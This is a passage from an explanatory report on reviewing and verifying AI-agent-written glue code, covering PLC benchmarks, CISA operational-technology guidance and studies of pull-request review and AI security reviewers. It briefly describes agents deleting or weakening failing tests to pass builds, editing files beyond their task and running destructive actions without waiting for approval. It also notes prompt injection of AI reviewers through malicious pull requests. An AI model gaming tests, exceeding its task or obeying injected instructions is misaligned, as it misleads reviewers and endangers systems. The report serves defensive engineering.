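However, the benchmark's scoring does not measure how dangerous a failure is. Another program turned on a light one scan late, a delay of a fiftieth of a second at 50 scans a second. The benchmark counts this as a failure, just as it would a motor that started at the wrong time.

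### What formal verification leaves out

The 72.6% that Tu and colleagues report is the share of programs for which the model checker confirmed at least 80% of the properties. A program could therefore pass without being proved correct. Tasks averaged about five properties, so many programs could pass with one unconfirmed, and that one might concern an interlock.

The same figure may also understate how many programs worked, because a property counted as unmet whenever the checker reached no conclusion. In a separate set of 1,293 programs, 32 used a common type of timer, and the checker reached no conclusion on any of their 174 properties. This is a serious gap because timing is one of the main differences between controller code and ordinary software. Running the program can help fill it, but only for situations somebody thinks to test.

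In one refinery task, a controller had to use a setting of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when a sensor failed, with the sensor failure taking priority. SemaPLC's first version of the code compiled but used 2,500 in both cases. A test run exposed the mistake, and the model corrected it.

The tasks in existing projects are closest to glue code, because the new program must connect its signals to parts that already exist. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash and all of SemaPLC's checks in place, 18.2% of the output checks still failed because the expected output was missing, and 3.3% failed because the program did not build or run. As in DryRun's experiment with web applications, the model sometimes wrote the parts without connecting them.

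Tu and colleagues also report that AI assistance cut development time by an average of 45% in internal projects at the robot maker KUKA. Several of them work at KUKA, which uses SemaPLC in a product. The figure does not show whether the finished code was safer or needed fewer repairs later.

The studies disagree about how much these systems help. SemaPLC had the highest pass rate with every model in its developers' tests. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt it with GPT-4o under a limited budget, 45.9% of its programs passed, compared with 72.8% when they asked GPT-4o for the code directly. Their own system, CycleGen, did best in their tests. The budget and changes to the software may explain much of the difference, but a published improvement may not carry over to a plant's own equipment, so the plant should test it there.

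### Tests with a simulated plant

A program can produce the right outputs and still fail because the equipment responds more slowly than the program allows for. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that must hold an object before a lift raises it. The generated program closes the gripper, waits for a fixed time and then starts the lift. If the gripper needs slightly longer, the lift rises without the object. Waiting for a sensor to confirm the grip would prevent this.

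To catch such mistakes, Kim and colleagues connected the programs to a simulated plant, in which each output changes the equipment and the equipment's new state determines the next sensor readings. They created 100 tasks and ran them under 473 sets of conditions in total. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks combine several functions of one job, and hard tasks have independent jobs sharing equipment. GPT-5.5, with one attempt at each program and no tools, had these results:

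| Difficulty | Moving equipment: success | Moving equipment: safety violations | Handling objects: success | Handling objects: safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 73.3% | 1.7% | 97.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 75.6% | 7.1% | 93.1% | 1.8% |
| Hard | 16.0% | 65.1% | 27.9% | 32.2% |

A safety violation means that the program broke a stated rule, for example by moving equipment without the required interlock. Kim and colleagues count violations separately from task completion because a program can finish its job and still break a rule on the way. A low violation rate does not by itself show that a model writes safe code, since programs that do very little have few chances to do something dangerous. GPT-4o completed only 1% of the medium tasks that involved handling objects, and none of its programs that ran broke a safety rule.

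The fall in success on hard tasks matters because glue code often connects independent jobs to shared equipment. The simulation leaves out contact forces, and Kim and colleagues have not compared it with measurements from physical equipment, so the rates may differ in a real plant. A separate safety system might also stop some violations before they did damage.

Kim and colleagues then gave GPT-5.5 four systems for checking and repairing its programs, including adapted versions of LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC and SemaPLC. None improved the results consistently. In this comparison, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 22.9% of cases without them on the hard tasks that involved moving equipment, and in at most 12.5% with any of them.

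One program written by Agents4PLC passed its formal checks but could never finish its task, which was to hand an object to a receiver. The program would not release the object until the receiver confirmed having it, but the receiver could confirm this only after the release. The checks missed the problem because the agents had written the same misunderstanding into both the program and the properties it was checked against.

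Model-written tests can also reject correct code. In a small trial by Chen and colleagues, only 75 of 138 usable sets of model-written tests fully accepted a program known to be correct. An engineer who knows the equipment should therefore write or at least review the most important properties, especially those for interlocks.

None of these studies measured security. A lift program could pass every test and still accept requests from any computer on the library's network. The studies also tested the controller's program, not the script that passes a model's output to it, so they don't show how often models put passwords into such scripts, request too much access or omit a limit check.

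### Official guidance from December 2025

CISA and its partners published their guidance on 3 December 2025, and its version history lists no later edition. It covers AI in operational technology generally, but several recommendations apply directly to glue code. For a script that lets an AI assistant operate the book lift, they would mean roughly this:

| Recommendation | For the book lift |
|---|---|
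| Limit active control by AI without a person involved | A librarian confirms a movement before the lift starts |
| Test outside production first, then with realistic hardware | The script works with a simulated lift and a spare controller before the real one |
| Return to ordinary automation or manual control if the AI fails | The buttons on each floor work without the script |
| Set safe operating limits and watch for unusual behaviour | The controller rejects unknown floors, and staff get a warning about repeated requests |
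| Log the AI under its own identity | The log shows whether the assistant or a librarian requested a movement |
| Avoid giving AI lasting access to the equipment's network | The lift sends out its status, and the assistant cannot connect to the controller whenever it likes |

The last recommendation suits an assistant that only analyses data, because data can leave the equipment's network without anything coming back. It is harder to follow when the assistant sends commands, because they have to come into that network. The safest arrangement is probably for the assistant to suggest a movement and a person to enter it through the existing software.

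Staff can realistically confirm each trip of a book lift that moves ten times a day. But the ventilation script changes a fan's speed every five minutes, and staff would soon approve every request without looking. CISA warns that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice. Fixed limits in the controller are therefore more dependable for frequent, minor adjustments, and people can concentrate on unusual ones.

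CISA says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". This clearly rules out asking a model, while a lift is running, whether it is safe to move with a door open. It is less clear whether a model may write the interlock that makes this decision. CISA defines an AI-enabled system as one with at least one AI component. The ventilation script qualifies because it calls a model, but a lift program that a model wrote last year may contain no AI. Mistakes in the lift program would be just as dangerous, so an organisation would do well to apply the testing and fallback recommendations to both.

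*From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes a controller-programming assistant designed by Fraunhofer researchers. The assistant's access increases in stages, from answering questions to deploying code, and the engineer stays in control of every step with a real-world effect.

All of CISA's recommendations are voluntary. In October 2026, CISA, the NSA and the standards agency NIST published ten practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, which are also voluntary, according to Townsend (2026) in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

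Organisations also cannot assume that the older protections are in place. Greig (2026) reports in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* that an industry coalition asked CISA in October to make basic security rules mandatory for operational technology that federal agencies own. The coalition pointed to attacks on hundreds of US water systems, where many of the affected devices had default passwords or none and were not separated from other networks. If an agent writes an insecure script for a network like that, little else may stop an outsider from reaching the equipment.

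### Why the lack of known incidents is weak evidence

There appears to be no confirmed public case in which code that an agent wrote for a plant's owner moved equipment wrongly. Public warnings have concerned attackers rather than failures in owners' own code. In August 2026, US agencies reported that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*).

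The lack of a known case is only weak evidence that such code is safe. Many operators have no duty to publish the cause of a stoppage, and a machine that jams for an hour rarely makes the news. Authorship can also be as hard to establish as it was for the outages, because an engineer can copy a few lines from a chat window into a controller, and the finished program won't show where they came from.

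An invented calculation shows how little the silence may mean. Suppose that 200 plants use agent-written control code, that each has a 1% chance of a wrong movement in a year, and that one such incident in ten becomes public with the agent's part known. The chance that the public hears of no case in a year is then

(1 − 0.01 × 0.1)^200 ≈ 82%.

If the code were ten times as dangerous, the chance of a year without incidents would fall to about 13%. Such a year would therefore be some evidence against a very high failure rate, but it could not distinguish a small risk from none. If only 20 plants used the more dangerous code, the chance of a year without incidents would be about 82%.

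CISA recommends logging AI under its own identity, which would help investigators when an agent operates equipment. If an agent only wrote the program, investigators would also need a record from the plant of who or what wrote each version.

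## How agent-written changes are reviewed

Review is supposed to catch mistakes before something goes wrong, while a record of who wrote a program helps investigators afterward. In most software projects, review happens in a pull request, where the reviewer sees the edited lines, a description and the results of automatic tests. For glue code, much of what determines whether a change is safe is outside the pull request.

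Suppose that the town library runs a script every night that deletes reader accounts nobody has used for five years. An agent moves the cut-off date out of the script and into a setting on the server:

```
before: delete_accounts(last_used_before = "2021-12-01")
after:  delete_accounts(last_used_before = setting("cutoff"))
```

Nobody has created the setting on the live server, and the account service treats a missing date as no limit. The script's credential also lets it delete staff accounts, and the catalogue erases a reader's loans when their account is deleted. The edited line shows none of this and looks like a sensible improvement. Each fact is in a different system, and perhaps nobody at the library knows all of them.

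Written information can be just as scattered. Atlassian's *The agentic pivot*, a survey report from a company that sells project-management software, describes reviewers having to piece together requirements from a ticket, standards from the documentation and important decisions from a chat thread. A flaw can also be spread over several changes. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) describes vulnerabilities at Airbnb that took more than one pull request to introduce. For example, one pull request added unsafe code behind a switch and a later one turned the switch on, and a reviewer could reasonably have approved either alone.

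### Merging and closing times

In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to agents' security work in AIDev's 33,596 pull requests from popular projects. A keyword search found 2,598 candidates, and two researchers read them and kept the 1,293 whose main purpose was to prevent, detect or fix a security problem. Requests were chosen for this purpose rather than for containing flaws, so a request that adds a login check is included but a page layout change that leaks a password is not.

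Developers merged 61.5% of closed security-related pull requests, compared with 77.3% of other closed pull requests. The median time to close was 3.92 hours for security-related pull requests and 0.11 hours (less than seven minutes) for the rest. Siddiq and colleagues interpret these differences as closer scrutiny of security work.

However, the mix of agents explains much of the difference. Codex dominates this dataset but opened only about a fifth of the security requests, and developers closed its requests within minutes whatever they were about.

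| Agent | Median hours to close: security | Median hours to close: other | Merged: security | Merged: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 0.07 | 0.02 | 86.6% | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 1.08 | 0.89 | 76.5% | 74.5% |
| Claude Code | 5.13 | 1.71 | 58.6% | 73.6% |
| Devin | 23.76 | 7.68 | 52.1% | 55.8% |
| Copilot | 18.32 | 12.87 | 49.6% | 55.5% |

Security pull requests took about 36 times as long as others overall, but only 1.2 to 3.5 times as long as others from the same agent. The gap in merge rates also shrank within each agent except Claude Code, whose gap was close to the overall figure but is based on only 67 security requests. Developers merged security work about as often as other work when descriptions had up to 69 words, but when descriptions were longer, they merged 53.4% of security requests and 60.2% of the rest.

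Neither measure shows how carefully anyone read the code. A request may sit unread overnight, and another may close within a minute because the developer had already spent an hour reading the code in the agent's window or because nobody read it. Developers also reject sound changes, for example when a colleague has already solved the problem.

Merge rates and closing times support opposite conclusions about whether developers were stricter with agents or with people. In the same projects, developers merged 79.2% of 634 human-written security requests, a higher share than for agents, which suggests that they were stricter with agents. But the human requests took longer to close, with a median of 7.00 hours, which would suggest that they were stricter with people. Comments are somewhat better evidence of attention. Agents' security requests received 2.5 on average and their other requests 1.0,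 though automated reviewers may have written some of them. Siddiq and colleagues caution that merging and delay reflect the risk that reviewers perceive, and don't show whether the code is secure.

Rejected security requests tended to have longer titles and more changed lines, averaging 2,720 lines compared with 1,873 for merged ones. Words such as "password" or "token" in the title did little to predict rejection. The most accurate text-based model predicted the outcome correctly 71% of the time, compared with about 62% for always guessing "merged". Most of the reasons for rejection therefore probably lie outside the request's text, in the project's practices or the reviewer's knowledge of the project.

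Security pull requests that changed configuration or compliance files closed after a median of 0.86 hours, compared with 9.95 hours for those that added security features. Codex wrote more than a third of the configuration requests, which accounts for some of the difference. The speed is still a concern for glue code, because a short permission change can do more damage than a long new feature, and developers seem to spend less time on it.

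### Vulnerabilities named in pull requests

A reviewer may examine a pull request more closely if it cites a known vulnerability by an identifier, such as its number in the public CVE catalogue. In *Who Said CVE?*, Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel (2026) counted these identifiers in pull requests from the AIDev projects between January and the start of August 2025. Bots, mostly simple programs that propose updates to vulnerable libraries, made 5,345 of the mentions (69.1%). Human accounts made 2,302, and coding agents made 90 across 34 pull requests.

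Siddiq and colleagues found 1,293 security requests by agents in the same dataset, so a team that gave extra review only to requests with an identifier would miss nearly all of the agents' security work.

An identifier also doesn't prove that the change fixes the flaw, or that the flaw ever affected the project. *How Humans, Bots, and Agents Communicate About Vulnerabilities in Pull Requests* (Rooijendijk, Treude and Wessel, 2026) describes a planned test of this. The researchers will collect identifiers and ordinary phrases such as "SQL injection", and compare them with what Semgrep finds in the code before and after each pull request. They published the plan in June, before any results, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that suits the data. The study doesn't yet show how often the mentions match real flaws, and its answer will depend on which flaws Semgrep can detect.

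### Changes that pass the tests

Many teams use automated tests for part of code review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compares tests with reviewers in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The study used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects that uses tests to determine whether a model's solution works.

Four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR treats 68% as a full score, and a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that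 passed the tests.

Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, and others were badly written. Security was not a separate category. The models could not respond to review comments, and doing so would probably have rescued many changes. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The figure of one half is therefore not a current failure rate, but it does show that a reviewer can find faults in code that passes the tests, even when the changes are small. The human-written solutions in METR's sample averaged about 17 changed lines.

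The maintainers would have approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had accepted, so whether a change is approved depends partly on who reviews it.

### Checks before a merge and before a command runs

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* and AWS's *Balancing speed and safety* cover most of the practices that organisations now use. OWASP is a non-profit foundation that publishes security advice. The AWS guidance uses the company's own products as examples. Neither document measures how many flaws its advice prevents.

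**Approving the planned effects.** The library's reviewer would benefit most from seeing a list of the accounts that the new script is about to delete. Someone who expects 30 names and sees 14,000 will stop. Terraform's plan similarly lists proposed changes to cloud systems. The check takes time, because somebody has to be available and long lists are tedious to read. The live system may change after the approval, so the approval should cover one particular list and expire. The evidence for this check comes from incidents, not trials. A preview is no safeguard if the tool doesn't wait for an answer, as happened at DataTalks.Club. AWS recommends two approvals, one after the security scans and another just before deployment.

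AWS suggests a second reviewer for security-sensitive or unfamiliar changes, and Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access after the Cost Explorer interruption. A second review roughly doubles the reading time and can delay urgent repairs. If each reviewer independently missed 40% of flaws, both would miss 16%. The real gain would be smaller, because two people who read the same edited line lack the same facts about the server. The second reviewer would help more by checking something different, such as the list of accounts. The developer who asked the agent for the change should not count as an independent reviewer, since that person is closer to being its author. OWASP wants every AI-written change to have a responsible human owner.

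**Required checks.** AWS recommends scanning for secrets, then for flaws in the code, vulnerable libraries and unsafe infrastructure files, and stopping the build if a scan finds something critical. Automated checks can apply such rules consistently to every request, but false alarms tempt teams to work around them. AWS therefore suggests that failed checks block changes to the main version but only produce warnings on drafts. Tests also need protection, because an agent can make a failing build pass by deleting the failing test or making it less strict. OWASP recommends an automatic warning when a request removes tests, and having a person check why.

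AWS puts secret scanning first because it takes the fewest resources of any scan and the flaws it finds are serious. Ordinary review missed 81.1% of the genuine secrets in the sample that Sakib and colleagues examined. Staff have to sort real keys from placeholders. Scanning just before the merge is too late for a public project, where anyone can read a pull request as soon as it is open. A scan on the developer's computer catches secrets before they are uploaded, and a second scan before the merge catches those that got through because someone bypassed the first.

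**Short-lived, narrow credentials.** For commands that an agent runs before any review, OWASP recommends temporary credentials limited to the current task, and AWS recommends giving the agent's tools their own restricted credential instead of the developer's. These take work to set up, and a long job may fail when its token expires. A short lifetime mainly limits what a thief can do with a stolen token. It would have done little to prevent the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds, so narrow scope matters more for an agent's own mistakes. Stating the scope in the request also helps the reviewer. In the library's case, a reviewer who knew that the script's credential could delete only reader accounts would at least know the worst case.

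According to OWASP, agents routinely edit files unrelated to the task, and reviewers miss these edits because they concentrate on the change they expected. OWASP calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, but gives no figures. A CODEOWNERS file can require named people to approve any request that changes build files, deployment scripts or the instruction files that agents read at the start of each session. One bad instruction in those files can affect every later script. The owners may become a bottleneck, though. The rules also go by file name and location, so an organisation would have to find its glue code before they could cover, for example, a forty-line script with an administrator's token in an ordinary folder.

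### AI reviewers

A second model can read every request, including those that people don't have time to read. Two studies from late 2026 measured how often model reviewers find real flaws.

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, who work at Airbnb, tested AI reviewers on 40 vulnerabilities in the company's software. Outside researchers, hired testers or Airbnb's own engineers had confirmed the flaws, and the two traced each one to the pull request that introduced it. The AI reviewers saw the pull request and could open other files, but had no hint that anything was wrong. GPT-5.5 found 21 of the 40 flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 13 and Claude Opus 4.7 found 7. With so few cases, only the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus is statistically significant. GPT-5.5 also judged whether the findings were correct, which might have favoured its own findings.

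These rates are better than they look, because all 40 flaws had got past whatever checks the company used at the time. An AI reviewer that finds half of them would be a useful addition. But the sample leaves out the flaws that those checks caught, so it doesn't show that an AI reviewer could replace the checks.

Opus missed flaws in a way that is particularly relevant to glue code. In 12 of the 40 cases, it opened no other file and reported nothing. Most of these were small changes, such as a new parameter value, a feature switch, an added dependency or an edit to a configuration file. The instructions to miss a theoretical problem rather than raise a false alarm contributed to the lack of reports. When the models searched whole repositories for 49 known flaws under different instructions, Opus found 37% and Sonnet 71%.

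Besides lacking context, a review can fail to convey how serious a flaw is. In one case, Sonnet and GPT-5.5 read the same code, in which a service skipped a permission check. Sonnet called it an unconventional way to write code, while GPT-5.5 explained that anyone could use it to perform a privileged operation without logging in. A busy developer would probably ignore the first comment and act on the second.

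The other study used newer models and a larger sample. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, collected 265 historical changes that had introduced or failed to remove vulnerabilities in nine large projects, including Firefox and OpenSSL. A model got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Five of the eight models show the range:

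| Model | Flaws found | Estimated cost per review | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |

The differences among the top three are not statistically significant, so price is a poor guide to quality. Tools sold or published for security review were not reliably better. OpenAI's Codex Security had a detection rate 8.3 percentage points lower than the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool. Anthropic's security set-up raised the detection rate for Opus 5.5 by 7.7 points, at about ten times the typical cost.

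In 68% of the misses, the model flagged a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. One nine-line change to the download tool curl left a pointer to memory that the program might already have released. Four models reported a memory leak instead. A developer who followed that advice could fix the supposed leak, see the warning disappear and merge the real flaw. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore proposes scoring the decision to block a request separately from the diagnosis. Yang and colleagues summarise its results by saying that AI reviewers often block a request without identifying what is wrong with it.

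AWS advises reviewing code with a different model from the one that wrote it, because two sessions of the same model can share blind spots. The results partly support this. The three best models together found about nine in ten flaws, more than any of them found alone. But all eight models missed the same 23 flaws. If their mistakes had been unrelated, together they would have missed almost none, so different models evidently share many weaknesses too.

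There are two reasons to expect worse results on glue code. The models found nearly three quarters of the memory errors but only about half of the logic errors, and missing permission checks and wrongly connected parts are logic errors. The models also did worse when the cause was spread over several files. More importantly, both studies mostly leave out the files where glue code is found. Yang and colleagues excluded changes that only updated dependencies or build information, and the Airbnb study excluded flaws whose fix was not in application code. A comparable test on infrastructure files, automated builds and connectors would be more useful to the library than another test on Firefox.

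Neither study measured false alarms. In the larger study, the top models each listed the right finding first in only about half of the cases, so a developer who reads only the first comment would miss many flaws that the model had found.

An AI reviewer has credentials and reads text written by strangers. OWASP warns that a malicious pull request could contain instructions that make the reviewer reveal secrets or change the build. The reviewer should be able to comment on pull requests without having deployment credentials.

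### Whether people can keep up

People who think review is already overwhelmed can cite several surveys. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports one by Undo, which surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. They reported that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before their teams fully understand it, and 81% said their organisation had had an incident linked to AI coding tools in the past six months.

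Undo sells debugging tools, so it benefits if companies worry about code they don't understand. The leaders gave estimates, and "fully understand" can mean many things. The reported results include no matching figure for human-written code, which the author's colleagues often don't fully understand either. The survey is evidence that leaders are worried, but the 35% should not be treated as a measurement. LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) also reports 35%, but that is the share of teams in a different survey that would not ship AI-generated code because they couldn't assess the risk.

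In Atlassian's survey, 78% of leaders said that their teams still used the same peer review process for AI-generated code as before. That suggests the process is under strain but doesn't show that it fails. Usage data are a little firmer. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites CircleCI's analysis of 28 million runs on its automated build service. Activity rose by 59%, but the median team got 7% less through to its main version, and only 70.8% of builds succeeded. The 59% figure covers all teams together, while the 7% figure describes only the median team, so a few very active teams may account for much of the growth. The decline could also be due to failing builds rather than a shortage of reviewers.

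AWS and OWASP disagree about whether a person must review every change. AWS argues that sending every change to a person leads to reflexive approvals, and that automated checks may be enough for many low-risk changes. OWASP says that a person should review and approve all AI-generated code before it is deployed.

A hypothetical example shows why AWS's position is attractive. Suppose an organisation receives 800 pull requests a month and reading each one properly takes 20 minutes. Reading them all takes 267 hours. If 80 are dangerous, and two people each spend half an hour on every dangerous request while nobody reads the rest, review takes 80 hours and each dangerous request gets three times as much attention. But if the sorting rule wrongly labels one in ten dangerous requests as safe, eight a month go through without a human reader. Routing is worth it only if reviewers hurrying through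 all 800 would miss more dangerous requests than the rule does.

Effective review therefore depends on how changes are sorted, and size is a poor criterion. In Siddiq and colleagues' data, agents' requests with short descriptions already close within minutes, whether or not they concern security. The Airbnb test suggests that a model asked to judge the risk may also approve small configuration changes without opening another file. A better rule would sort changes by what the code can reach: whether it holds a production credential, can delete data, alters permissions or sends commands to equipment. Under that rule, a person would review the library's one-line edit along with the list of accounts, while a long rewrite of the opening-hours page could rely on automated checks.

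OWASP's stricter rule is still reasonable for an organisation that doesn't know what its scripts can reach, because it has no sound basis for calling any of them low-risk. For others, routing seems more realistic than asking the same number of people to read several times as much code. None of these studies has tested routing directly, but a company could do so by having people review a random sample of the changes its rule labelled safe and count the dangerous ones.
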